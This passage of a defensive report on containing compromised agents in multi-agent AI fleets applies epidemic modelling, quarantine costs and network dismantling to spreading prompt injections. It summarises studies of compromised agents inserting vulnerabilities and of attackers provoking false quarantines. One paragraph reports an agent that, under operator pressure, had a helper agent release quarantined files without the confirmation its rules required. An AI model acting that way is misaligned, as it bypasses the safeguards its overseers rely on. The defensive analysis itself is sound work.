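The figures for A, B and C use only each agent's own signals, but a compromised agent can also compromise an agent that reads its output. Suppose agent D reads A's output and the detector has not checked D yet. A is 60% likely to be compromised and the transmission probability is 0.3, so there is an 18% chance that A has compromised D. Including the 2% chance that D became compromised in some other way, D's probability of compromise is 1 − 0.82 × 0.98, or about 20%. If the detector now flags D, this rises to 80%, compared with 25% for C after the same flag.

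D's flag is also evidence about A, because D is more likely to trip the detector if A has compromised it. The likelihood ratio is 4.45, which raises A's probability of compromise from 60% to 87%. Using this 87% to recalculate D's probability would be a mistake, because it would count D's flag twice. D would rise to 86%, which would raise A again, and so on.

Belief propagation combines evidence across a graph without this kind of double counting. In the calculation, linked nodes exchange messages, which are separate from anything the agents write to each other. The message from A to D is based on the probability that A is compromised, given all the evidence except what came from D. It therefore still uses A's 60%, and D stays at 80%.

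In a larger graph, each node sends each neighbour a message that combines the node's own evidence with the messages from its other neighbours. The computer repeats this until the messages stop changing, then calculates each node's probability from that node's own evidence and all of its incoming messages.

Messages can also carry timing. *Bayesian inference of epidemics on networks via Belief Propagation* (Altarelli, Braunstein and colleagues, 2013) derives a version for diseases that spread through a network of contacts. Each message gives a probability to every combination of when a node became infected, how long it stayed infected and when the infection would have crossed the link. Timing matters because if D was compromised before A, A can't be the source. The computing time for each round of messages grows in proportion to the number of links, so the method is practical for large networks.

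In tests on simulated outbreaks in networks of 1,000 nodes, the method had to find the node that started the outbreak. It ranked the true source first in more than 70% of cases, even when it had no information about 60% of the nodes.

### Noisy tests and incomplete maps

A suspicion flag is a noisy test, and belief propagation can take its error rates into account. *The zero-patient problem with noisy observations* (Altarelli, Braunstein and colleagues, 2014) does this by adding a table with the probability of each test result for each true state. With tests that were wrong up to 40% of the time, the true source still ranked near the top on average, because the method can often detect a wrong result from the states of the node's neighbours. The same method can identify false test results and infected nodes that the tests missed.

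The method's accuracy depended heavily on when the tests were done. In one simulated outbreak with 20% noise, its accuracy in finding the source fell abruptly to chance once most infected nodes had recovered. The equivalent for agents would be to start investigating after the compromised sessions have ended and their contexts are gone. Operators should keep session contexts and message logs, even for sessions that looked healthy when they ended.

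In *Epidemic mitigation by statistical inference from contact tracing data*, Baker, Biazzo and colleagues (2020) used the probabilities to decide whom to test in a simulated population of 500,000. Each day they tested the people with the highest estimated risk and quarantined the whole household of anyone who tested positive. Ordinary contact tracing, which ranks people by their number of contacts with confirmed cases, kept the epidemic under control as long as tests missed no more than 19% of infections. Belief propagation stopped the epidemic even when tests missed 31%. The calculation assumed a much simpler disease than the one in the simulation, which suggests that an operator's model of spread doesn't have to be exact.

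Baker and colleagues ignore false positives because these only put a few more people in isolation and don't make the epidemic harder to control. An operator can't ignore them, because isolating a healthy coordinator may stop the work of 20 other agents. Their model also assumes that recovered people can't catch the disease again, but an agent can take in the same false instruction twice.

Belief propagation gives exact answers only on graphs without loops. If A writes to D, D writes to E and E writes back to A, evidence from A's flag can travel around the loop and return to A as if it were new. Fleets with shared memory have many such loops. The method often still works well on them, but its rankings tend to be more trustworthy than its probabilities. Bindi, Braunstein and Dall'Asta (2016), in *Predicting epidemic evolution on contact networks from partial observations*, tested only 10% of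 the nodes in networks with loops. Belief propagation ranked nodes by risk better than the simulation-based methods they compared it with. It also slightly overestimated the size of outbreaks, which they think was mainly because the messages usually failed to settle. If the probabilities are too high, an operator who isolates every agent above a fixed probability would isolate too many.

A wrong transmission probability also distorts the results. If A's true chance of compromising D were 0.05 instead of 0.3, a flagged D would be 46% likely to be compromised, not 80%. In a simulation with a true rate of 0.3, Braunstein and colleagues found that the calculation broke down when they assumed much higher rates. They could usually avoid this by estimating the rate from the test results. But even with the correct rates, the messages sometimes failed to settle in outbreaks with very few starting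 points and a high chance of transmission. This is worrying because operators most need to trace compromises that start rarely and spread easily.

Missing links weaken belief propagation more than missed infections do. Baker and colleagues hid the contacts of everyone who didn't use a tracing app. With 60% of people using it, only about 36% of contacts would be visible, since both people need the app. Belief propagation still slowed the epidemic and lowered its peak. It did far better than ordinary tracing, but much worse than it did with complete data. One missing link can change the decision about a single agent. If D reads A's output through a shared folder that isn't on the operator's map, a flag on D appears to imply a 25% probability of compromise when the correct figure is 80%.

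## What a false quarantine costs

An operator can estimate what isolating a healthy agent costs by adding up four losses. For the three agents in the example, these are:

| Loss from isolating a healthy agent | Worker A | Coordinator B | Research agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own work | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Work stalled in agents that depend on it | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| Lost context | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff time for inspection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
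| Total | 2 | 40 | 5 |

Because A has a spare, the operator loses only the half-finished work in A's context and the time spent inspecting it. B has no spare, and each of its 20 workers loses 1.8 units while waiting for instructions. B's total loss is 4 + 1.8 × the number of workers, or 13 units with 5 workers and 94 with 50. C also has many recipients, but they can carry on with its earlier findings and lose only 1 unit between them. To estimate stalled work, the operator should count the agents that can't continue without the suspect, which may be far fewer than the agents that receive its messages.

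A standby coordinator would greatly reduce the losses from isolating B. If the standby took over after a tenth of the time until the next review, the first two losses would fall from 37 units to 3.7, and the total to about 7. The standby would need an up-to-date list of who is doing what, which the operator would have to store outside B's context.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) offers some evidence that removing replaceable things does little harm. It tested defences against poisoned memories using only harmless memories. One defence, a model that judged each memory an agent retrieved, wrongly hid 2.2% of them. Agents therefore lost at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, but their accuracy did not fall detectably, presumably because they rarely needed the hidden memories.

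### Inspection and trust

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a detector for unapproved agents on company computers, estimates that a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. But the detector described earlier in this report raises 294 false alarms each time it reviews a fleet of 5,000 agents. At ten minutes each, they would take 49 hours, or a full working day for six people.

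Questioning a suspected agent instead of quarantining it can also cause harm. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied how agents react to false accusations. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code had correctly kept two suspicious files in quarantine, and its operator claimed this was a mistake. The agent at first refused to release the files without the confirmation its rules required. After the operator repeated the demand, the agent had a helper agent release them. An operator who questions a healthy agent should therefore ask for evidence without implying that the agent has done something wrong.

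The fifth cost, lost trust, builds up over many false alarms. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues, without measuring it, that a detector which interrupts every software build would lose its users' trust within a day. Even a partial loss of trust would lower the detector's effective detection rate. If tired staff released a third of flagged agents without looking at them, that rate would fall from 98% to 65%. Attackers could also exploit this inattention. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that an attacker can time a dangerous action for a busy period, when reviewers approve requests without reading them.

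### Agents that distrust one another

An operator can also make the agents more suspicious. This may stop an attack without a quarantine, but an agent that refuses a legitimate request has in effect quarantined a healthy agent. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, including a project manager and a robot engineer. They sent one agent a message designed to make the team mix chemicals that would explode. They tested every combination of defence and model with 12 such messages, using each message three times.

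They tested two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. The first was a safety instruction. The second was a "vaccine", a false memory in which the agent had already received a malicious request and handled it safely. The passive versions encouraged agents to be wary or refuse, while the active ones also encouraged them to stop the message from spreading. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents unusual but harmless instructions and counted how often they complied. The averages over five models were:

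| Defence | Runs that ended in an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 12.8% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 12.2% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 16.7% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 10.0% | 87.6% |

All four defences reduced the number of messages from compromised agents, by up to 2.8 per run for GPT-4 Turbo with the passive instruction. The active vaccine prevented the most explosions, but its lead over the instructions is within the margin of error. The difference in cooperation is much clearer. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the active instruction prevented every explosion, which would look perfect to an operator who measured nothing else, but it cut compliance with harmless requests from 91.7% to 16.7%.

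Following odd requests is a rough proxy for working well together, as Peigné and colleagues acknowledge, and the models they tested, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, are now very old. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same trade-off on newer models, but the jobs and most of the defences were different, so it isn't a replication. In one setting, several GPT-5.4 agents fixed bugs in the same codebase, and in some runs a compromised agent among them tried to slip in a vulnerability. A security instruction did not measurably reduce the share of bugs fixed by teams with no compromised agent, but it barely hindered the compromised agent, whose success rate fell from 72% to 64%.

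A monitor that checked each action cut that success rate to 12%. It also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the healthy jobs, but the agents usually found another way to do the work, and any drop in the share of bugs fixed was too small to detect. An isolated agent can't try another approach, so wrongly blocking one action should do much less harm than wrongly isolating the agent. Another defence had a second model summarise everything the agents' tools returned, to strip out hidden instructions. This lowered the share of bugs fixed by 9.2 percentage points even when there was no attack.

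### The McAfee update of April 2010

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers an update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a Windows system file, as a virus. Once McAfee's program had quarantined the file, a computer could shut down, crash or lose its network connection, according to a Microsoft alert that Newton (2010) relayed in *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*.

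The error affected at least thousands of computers and possibly hundreds of thousands, according to a news report from that day, later reposted by Fox News (2015). About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and turned away emergency patients without traumas. *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* (Reed, 2010) reports that about 8,000 of 25,000 computers went down at the university's health system and medical school. McAfee first said that the error had hit less than 0.5% of its business accounts, but changed this to "a small percentage" after customers objected, according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*.

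The repair was slow because the quarantine had cut off the network connection needed to undo it remotely. DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* explains that the tool that companies used to distribute updates had probably helped the faulty one spread faster, but couldn't reverse it on computers that had lost their connection. Technicians had to visit many machines in person. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* relays an estimate of 30 minutes' labour per computer, which would come to 4,000 hours for Michigan's 8,000 computers. An operator who isolates agents by revoking their credentials should check beforehand that they can restore access without relying on the isolated agents.

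The faulty update apparently affected only computers running one version of Windows XP with a particular scan setting, according to Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010). Computers with that configuration failed together, and the same could happen to a fleet of agents that share a model, a prompt and a detector. In *The Price of Safety*, a detector blocked only 0.4% of healthy turns, but it blocked the same three turns every time the researchers repeated the test. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026), a safety check wrongly stopped 4 of 250 harmless runs. The plans in all four runs contained cautious wording, such as a reminder to verify the user's permission. If an operator added that reminder to every agent's prompt, the check might stop many of them at once.

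An average false alarm rate doesn't show the risk of quarantining many healthy agents at once. Suppose each of 1,000 healthy agents has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each review, and the operator has 50 standbys. If the errors are independent, about 10 agents are quarantined at a time, and the standbys can easily cover for them. If all the agents share the same errors, there are usually no false alarms, but at about one review in a hundred all 1,000 agents are quarantined and 950 jobs are left uncovered. The average number of false alarms per review is 10 in both cases.

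When many identical agents trip a detector at the same moment, the operator should suspect the detector as well as the agents. If the alarms began just after a detector update, the operator could quickly check by running the previous version on the same logs. But a real compromise can also appear everywhere at once if the agents have all installed the same poisoned package. Releasing new detector versions to a small part of the fleet first would limit the damage from a faulty one. Michigan's staff limited the damage in a similar way by stopping the McAfee update before it reached the rest of their computers. Enough machines kept working that the university reported no harm to patient care.

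### Provoked quarantine

If suspicion automatically leads to isolation, an attacker can shut down healthy agents by making them look guilty. This is a denial-of-service attack, which stops a system from working without necessarily taking it over. The attacker might feed an agent material that makes its output resemble an attack, or use one compromised agent to accuse others. Isolating a healthy B, the coordinator, does more harm than a compromised agent does directly, so an attacker who only wants disruption may prefer to frame B. Yang and colleagues note that defences can become targets but found little systematic evidence on such attacks, so it is unclear how easy they would be in practice.

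The operator can require corroboration from a second signal that the attacker can't influence. Suppose the attacker can trip B's detector, but the operator isolates B only if B has also just used a new credential. As before, 10% of healthy agents and 45% of compromised ones use a new credential between reviews. The attack then succeeds 10% of the time, and the operator loses an average of 4 units instead of 40. But the operator would also leave 55% of flagged, compromised coordinators running. That may be acceptable for B, but it makes little sense for A, since isolating A means a loss of only 2 units.

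The operator can also cap how many agents the system may isolate at once without a person's approval. With a cap of ten workers like A and one coordinator like B, false alarms could cost at most 10 × 2 + 40 = 60 units before the next review. A cap would also have helped in the McAfee case, because it limits the harm whether the false alarms come from an attacker or a faulty update.

A cap on quarantines also slows the response to a real outbreak. An attacker could fill the cap with false alarms to keep the agents it controls out of quarantine. To make this harder, the operator can reserve part of the cap for cases that staff have confirmed and rate-limit suspected agents that don't fit under it.

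Standby replacements reduce the damage from each successful provocation, but a standby with the same model, prompt and inputs as the original may trip the same detector soon after. A safer standby would run on a different model and be kept away from the material that triggered the first alarm. Withholding that material also helps if the alarm was genuine, because the standby won't read whatever compromised the original.

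### The cost of waiting

All these precautions leave some compromised agents at work for longer. Suppose the operator leaves one of the three agents alone until the next review, and each agent that this one compromises in the meantime does 10 units of harm of its own. If B is compromised, it does 10 units of harm directly and compromises six other agents on average, which add 60 more, for a total of 70.

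| | Cost of isolating it if healthy | Cost of leaving it alone if compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 2 | 13 |
| Coordinator B | 40 | 70 |
| Research agent C | 5 | 34 |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, since they leave out any agents that the newly compromised ones go on to compromise. For all three agents, a missed compromise does more harm than a false quarantine. But B is 90% likely to be healthy, so the operator also has to weight each harm by its probability.

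Hagag and colleagues' results show the same trade-off in a real monitor. Raising its threshold for blocking an action from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced false blocks in 50 healthy jobs from 27 to 3, but raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%. If 2% of jobs involve a compromised agent, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than about 130 false blocks. At 10%, the figure is 24. *The More the Better?* (2026), which compared single AI reviewers with teams at finding defects in financial memos, similarly reports that the rarer defects are, the more harm a missed one must do to justify extra false alarms.

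A vulnerability in released software could easily do more harm than 130 retries, so the lower threshold may well be right for blocking single actions. That threshold would be much harder to justify if every alarm isolated a coordinator and stopped 20 workers.

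## Which removals stop the spread: percolation and immunization

An operator who considers A, B and C separately may overlook how isolating one agent affects the paths between the others. Suppose two teams of agents communicate only through a go-between. Isolating the go-between stops a compromise in one team from reaching the other, even though the go-between has only two links. Isolating an agent with more links inside one of the teams may help much less, because messages can go around it. Physicists and epidemiologists have studied which removals break up a network, mostly in work on the Internet and human diseases.

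### How a network falls apart

Percolation theory studies how well connected a network remains as nodes or links disappear. Suppose an operator isolates randomly chosen agents one by one. At first, most of the remaining agents belong to one large connected piece, and a compromise that starts anywhere in it could eventually reach all of it. At the percolation threshold, that piece breaks up into small fragments, and a compromise can then reach only the few agents in its own fragment. D'Souza, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explosive phenomena in complex networks* that large-scale connectivity is necessary for an airline network but a liability in an epidemic. A fleet of agents needs connectivity and is also endangered by it, because the links that agents use for their work can also spread a compromise.

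The threshold depends on how many ways onward a compromise finds when it arrives at a new agent. An agent with 18 links is nine times as likely to be at the end of a random link as an agent with two. Because of this, the agent at the end of a random link has k2/k1 links on average, where k1 is the mean number of links per agent and k2 is the mean of the squared number. The compromise arrived along one of those links, so k2/k1 − 1 lead onward. If the operator isolates a random share f of the fleet, only a share 1 − f of the onward links still lead to a working agent. The large piece vanishes when the average number of usable onward links falls to 1, which happens at

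f = 1 − 1/(k2/k1 − 1)

In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this formula and calculated that more than 99% of the Internet's nodes would have to fail at random before the network broke into small, disconnected pieces.

The formula assumes that a compromise crosses every link it meets. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, added a transmission probability T, which multiplies the number of onward links:

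f = 1 − 1/(T × (k2/k1 − 1))

The product T × (k2/k1 − 1) is the reproduction number once a compromise has begun to spread. Newman's method isn't exact when some nodes stay infectious longer than others, but *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* found that its threshold is still correct.

### Two example fleets

Both fleets in this example are large and randomly wired, and for now we ignore the direction of links. In the first fleet, every agent has 4 links. A compromise that reaches an agent can spread through the other 3, so the operator would have to isolate 1 − 1/3 = 67% of the agents at random to break up the network. At a transmission probability of 0.3, the reproduction number is only 0.9, and outbreaks die out without intervention. The first compromised agent compromises 1.2 of its 4 healthy contacts on average, and the average outbreak reaches 1 + 1.2/(1 − 0.9) = 13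 agents.

In the second fleet, 90% of agents have 2 links and 10% are hubs with 18. The average is 3.6 links, slightly fewer than in the first fleet, but half of all links lead to a hub. A compromise that spreads along a link therefore reaches an agent with 17 onward links half of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 9. The threshold rises to 89%. With a transmission probability of 0.3, the reproduction number is 2.7, and the operator would have to isolate 63% of the fleet at random.

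Isolating only the hubs, a tenth of the fleet, is enough to stop the spread. A compromise that reaches one of the remaining agents would have one onward link, but half of those links led to hubs that are now isolated. That leaves an average of 0.5 usable onward links, so the network splits into small, disconnected groups, and the spread stops even if a compromise crosses every link. At a transmission probability of 0.3, an outbreak that starts in one of the remaining agents would reach 1.35 agents on average.

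### Which agents to remove first

Epidemiologists call a node immunized if it can neither catch an infection nor pass it on. Random immunization needs no map of the network but has to cover nearly every node. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, by Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, reports that stopping measles requires immunizing 95% of the population. Targeted immunization starts with the nodes that have the most links, so it requires knowing how many links each node has. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* found that networks that survive random removals are sensitive to the removal of their most connected nodes.

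Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed acquaintance immunization, which finds hubs without a map of the network. The operator picks a random agent, then immunizes one of that agent's contacts, also chosen at random. In the second fleet, this raises the chance of picking a hub from 10% for a random agent to 50% for a random contact.

Another approach is to look at a few random nodes, immunize the one with the most links, and repeat. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (Liu, Sanhedrai and colleagues, 2020) found that in random networks with an average of four links per node, looking at about ten nodes at a time worked almost as well as knowing the whole network.

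Applied to the second fleet, the formulas from these papers give the following minimum shares to isolate:

| Agents isolated | If a compromise crosses every link | If the transmission probability is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 89% | 63% |
| Random contacts of random agents | 33% | 18% |
| The best connected of ten random agents, repeatedly | 27% | 13% |
| The agents with the most links | 9.4% | 6.7% |

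Random isolation works in this fleet almost entirely because it happens to remove hubs. With 1,000 agents and a transmission probability of 0.3, an operator isolating agents at random has to isolate 630 to stop the spread, and 63 of those are hubs. An operator who targets hubs can stop it by isolating only 67.

The operator should isolate somewhat more agents than these minimums. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) reports that removing nodes in the most efficient order makes the large connected piece disappear abruptly. Stopping slightly too early may therefore leave much of the fleet connected.

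### Agents with few links but important positions

Ranking agents by their number of links ignores where those links lead. If several hubs mostly talk to one another, isolating the last of them adds little once the others are isolated. In *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, Morone and Makse (2015) proposed a measure called collective influence. A node's score is its number of links minus 1, multiplied by a sum over all the nodes exactly a chosen distance away, such as two steps. Each of those nodes adds its own number of links minus 1 to the sum.

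Suppose agent X has 4 links, each to a hub with 13 links, and agent Y has 10 links, each to an agent with 2 links. At a distance of one step, X's collective influence is 3 × (4 × 12) = 144 and Y's is 9 × (10 × 1) = 90. X ranks higher although Y has more than twice as many links. After removing the top-ranked agent, the operator recalculates the scores, because that agent's neighbours may now be less important.

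Morone and Makse tested the measure on a network of Twitter users, removing the users it ranked highest until the network had broken up completely. Removing the same number of users by simpler rankings left 30–70% of the network in one connected piece. Breaking the network up completely with those rankings took about 50% more removals.

Another useful measure is betweenness, which reflects how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. It would pick out the go-between described at the start of this section, which has two links. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes betweenness as the basis of one of the most effective targeted strategies, but the operator needs a map of the whole network to calculate betweenness.

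Finding the smallest set of removals that breaks up a network is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast on large networks. *NetBreaker* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 approximate methods on 185 networks, ignoring the direction of links. The machine-learning methods did not consistently beat the strongest older ones, so an operator probably has little reason to train a model for this. In a small fleet, the operator can check every option, since twenty agents have only 1,140 possible sets of three.

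### When removals have different prices

All of these strategies are meant to minimise the number of removals, but isolating a hub usually does more harm than isolating another agent. Suppose that in the second fleet, with 1,000 agents, isolating a healthy hub does 40 units of harm, as for coordinator B, and isolating any other healthy agent does 2, as for worker A. At a transmission probability of 0.3, random isolation would do about 3,650 units of harm and isolating 67 hubs would do 2,680. Targeting hubs isolates 89% fewer agents but reduces the harm by only 27%.

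Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Network Dismantling*, gave each node a weight for how undesirable its removal is and looked for the set of nodes with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks up the network. Their method splits the network roughly in half where the halves can be separated at a low total weight, then chooses a low-weight set of nodes whose removal severs the links between them. It repeats this on each half until the pieces are small enough.

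Ren and colleagues tested their method on an online social network, weighting each removal by the user's number of links. They compared methods at the point where the removed users accounted for 40% of all links. A leading method that ignored the weights left 80% of the network in one piece, which was worse than random removal, at about 75%. Ren and colleagues' method left 62%. In a second test, on the world's airports, they weighted each closure by the airport's passenger traffic. To shrink the largest connected piece to 80% of its original size, their method closed airports with 6% of all passenger traffic, compared with 25% for the method that ignored the weights.

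A fixed disruption estimate for each agent can be misleading when agents depend on each other. If a coordinator has a standby, isolating either one may cause little disruption, but isolating both stops the workers. The operator would have to estimate the disruption from isolating such pairs together.

### When part of the network is missing from the map

Targeted strategies are less effective when the map of the network is incomplete. Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data*, simulated outbreaks in networks of 1,000 people, modelled on a population in Colorado Springs at high risk of HIV. They hid some of the people, chose whom to immunize from those still visible, and ran the outbreak through the full network. Without immunization, an average of 58% of people became infected. Immunizing the 10% with the most known links reduced this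 to 4% when everyone was visible, but only to 24% when 80% were hidden, because the 100 people to immunize had to come from the 200 still visible and most of the hubs were not among them.

Random immunization was the worst strategy at every level of missing data. Acquaintance immunization did worse than targeting by links when most people were visible, but some versions did better than targeting by links once 50–80% were hidden. In one version, the researchers added each newly named contact to the list of people they could choose next. Hubs are the people most likely to be named, and this version did slightly better when more people were hidden at the start.

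An operator could use the same idea to improve the interaction graph. If a folder that is missing from the graph appears in the logs of all of a few dozen randomly chosen agents, it is probably a hub. This only works if the logs record every file an agent reads.

Rosenblatt and colleagues also tested networks modelled on friendships in a school, where few people had far more links than the rest. With 40% of people hidden and 10% immunized, targeting by links reduced the share infected by 5 percentage points more than random immunization did, compared with 14 points in the Colorado Springs networks. Targeting should therefore help less when agents all have similar numbers of links.

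### Hardening hubs and isolating suspects

Unlike a vaccinated person, an isolated agent can't keep working. The closest equivalent of vaccination is to make an agent harder to mislead without taking it out of service, for instance with the one-paragraph warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. In the formulas, an agent that never adopts or passes on a compromise counts as removed, so the rankings above are most useful before an incident, as a list of agents to harden first.

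There is some evidence that hubs matter in populations of language models too. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents using response probabilities taken from four models, including GPT-4o. Linked pairs of agents tried to agree on one of two words. Once the population had settled on one word, the researchers made some agents insist on the other. In a network with strong hubs, the median share of insistent agents needed to change the population's choice was 3% when they were the hubs, 16% when they were chosen at random, and 35% when they were the agents with the fewest links. In a network with links spread more evenly, the shares were 6%, 13% and 15%.

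The simulated agents were choosing a word, and an injected instruction may spread quite differently. But the results suggest that a few compromised hubs could have as much effect as a far larger number of other compromised agents.

Immunization strategies choose nodes by their position, whether or not they are infected, whereas quarantine targets suspects. *BlindGuard* (2025), a defence for groups of agents, cuts the links of any agent its detector flags, wherever it is in the network. If the operator of the second fleet knows that only one agent is compromised, and that agent has two links, isolating it is enough. Isolating 67 healthy hubs instead would cost 2,680 units and leave the compromised agent free to do direct harm. Position matters more when the operator doesn't know which agents are compromised or how far the compromise has spread.

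### Small fleets with one-way links

The percolation formulas describe very large networks, and the threshold is less sharp in small ones. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, simulated the spread of a false claim among 32 agents and counted an outbreak if at least seven adopted it. With a reproduction number of 0.64, 4.6% of runs led to an outbreak. The share rose to 19.6% at 1.2 and 58.4% at 2.4. Lowering the reproduction number below 1 reduces the risk in a small fleet, but the risk doesn't drop suddenly at 1.

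Cutting links may not help in one case from the same paper, where an agent sends a fixed number of messages and divides them among its contacts. The number of contacts then has no effect on the threshold. Suppose a compromised coordinator has 20 tasks to hand out and the operator isolates 10 of its 20 workers. The other 10 may then receive two tasks each, which gives each of them twice as many opportunities to be compromised. The operator would also have to limit the coordinator's messages.

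Direction matters too. In the second fleet, suppose that each ordinary agent has one incoming and one outgoing link, and consider two ways to arrange the hubs' 18 links:

- Each hub reads from 9 agents and writes to 9.
- Half of the hubs read from 18 agents and write to none, while the other half write to 18 and read from none.

The undirected formula gives a reproduction number of 2.7 in both cases. With one-way links, the average number of onward links is the mean of (incoming × outgoing links) divided by the mean number of incoming links. For the first arrangement this is 9/1.8 = 5, so the reproduction number at a transmission probability of 0.3 is 1.5 and outbreaks can grow. For the second it is 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, so the reproduction number is 0.15. No compromise can pass through a hub in the second arrangement, but a hub that writes to 18 agents could still compromise 5.4 of them on average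 if the outbreak started there.

Links between agents also come and go, so a ranking based on last week's messages may miss an agent that became a hub this morning.

For a real fleet, simulating the spread is therefore better than relying on the formulas. The operator can take the latest interaction graph, choose a starting agent, and let the compromise cross each arrow with the estimated transmission probability. Repeating this thousands of times, with and without each possible removal, shows how many compromises that removal would prevent on average. A faster alternative is to compare how much each removal lowers the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the network. *Network node immunization* (2026) uses this approach to choose a fixed number of nodes. If the matrix is the next-generation matrix from earlier, its largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number.

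### Cutting a link or a shared store

Often the best thing to remove is something the agents share, rather than an agent. Suppose ten agents read and write the same shared memory. Each can reach the other nine through it, so the memory creates 90 arrows in the interaction graph. Isolating one agent removes 18 of these arrows. Making the memory read-only stops all ten agents from passing on anything new through it, while letting them otherwise continue to work. The operator would still have to check the notes already stored there.

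A single permission can be an even better target. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a smart-home assistant that answered users' questions and controlled a desk lamp. The assistant had read a corrupted schedule, and the alert came 15 seconds after it started work. Without intervention, it sent an average of 13 faulty lamp commands after the alert. Blocking the schedule once the alert came prevented none of them, because the assistant had already read it. Shutting down the assistant's whole team prevented all of them but left users without answers.

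Airlock also prevented all 13, but withdrew only the assistant's permission to control the lamp. It scores each possible restriction by how much healthy work it would stop, then looks for the set with the lowest total score that blocks every path from the bad data to a protected action. It counts only restrictions that can take effect before the action happens. In tests where the bad data had spread widely, this preserved 46 percentage points more healthy work than quarantining everything the data had reached.

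The assistant kept answering questions, but its answers still relied on the corrupted schedule. Zhan and colleagues had decided in advance that only device commands needed protection. An operator whose agents give medical or financial advice would have to protect the answers too, and the least disruptive cut might then be to isolate the assistant. Airlock also relies on the faulty output already being identified and on complete records of what each agent read.

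## Choosing an action for each agent

Let p be an agent's probability of compromise, H the harm that isolating it prevents if it is compromised, and c the cost of isolating it if it is healthy. Isolation prevents pH units of harm on average and loses (1 − p)c, so it is better than doing nothing when

pH > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(c + H)

For worker A, H is 13 and c is 2, so the operator should consider isolation once A's probability of compromise passes 2/15, or 13%. The threshold is also 13% for research agent C, but 36% for coordinator B.

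H includes the harm from onward spread, so extra recipients lower the threshold, while extra disruption raises it. For a coordinator, these effects nearly cancel out. B's threshold would be 34% with 5 workers and 37% with 50, because each extra worker is both a possible victim and an agent that stalls without instructions. If C had 20 recipients instead of 8, and all of them could keep working without it, its threshold would fall to about 7%. Operators should therefore be quickest to isolate agents whose output many others read but few depend on.

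### Solving the example

The same calculation works for any action. A rate limit on B prevents 80% of the 60 units of harm from spread, or 48 units, and costs 3 if B is healthy. At a 10% probability of compromise, its net benefit is 0.1 × 48 − 0.9 × 3 = 2.1 units. A reset prevents 90% of H, because it works 90% of the time. The net benefits of all the actions, compared with leaving the agent alone, are:

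| Action | Worker A (60%) | Coordinator B (10%) | Research agent C (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | **7.0** | −29.0 | 4.8 |
| Reset | 6.6 | −7.2 | **6.9** |
| Rate limit | 0.2 | **2.1** | 2.6 |

The operator should isolate A, rate-limit B and reset C, for a total gain of 16 units. Isolating all three would leave the operator about 17 units worse off than doing nothing, and the loss would come entirely from isolating B.

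B's best action changes as the evidence against it grows:

| Probability that B is compromised | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | Leave alone |
| 6% to 44% | Rate limit |
| 44% to 78% | Reset |
| Above 78% | Isolate |

Each boundary is the probability at which two actions have the same net benefit. A rate limit and a reset are equally good when 48p − 3(1 − p) = 63p − 15(1 − p), which gives p = 12/27, or 44%.

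Isolating B is better than doing nothing when the probability that it is compromised is at least 36%, but a milder action may be better still. At 40%, isolation would gain 4 units, while a rate limit would gain 17.4. The threshold rule is therefore enough to decide when to consider isolation, but the operator still has to compare it with the other available actions.

### How far to trust the answer

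The inputs are guesses, but isolating B remains a mistake if any one of them doubles or halves. Even if two inputs change at once in the direction that favours isolation, isolating B loses at least 2 units. The case for rate-limiting B is weaker. Leaving B alone becomes slightly better if any one of these is halved: B's probability of compromise, the transmission probability or the harm each compromised agent does. The same happens if the loss from the rate limit doubles.

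Resetting C is best unless resets work only half as often as assumed, in which case isolation is better. For A, isolation and a reset are so close that several of the changes reverse their order, but one of the two is always best. These shifts matter little in practice, because keeping the original action never loses more than 1.7 units on any agent.

A larger error in the estimate of direct harm could matter more. If a compromised B could delete a customer database, the direct harm might be several hundred units instead of 10, and a rate limit would not prevent the deletion. If the direct harm is above about 113 units, the operator should reset B even at a 10% probability of compromise.

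H also leaves out later rounds of spread. In the earlier fleet where an outbreak that starts with a coordinator reaches 17.5 sessions on average, including those rounds would raise H for B from 70 to 175 and lower the isolation threshold to 19%. A rate limit would still be the best choice at 10%.

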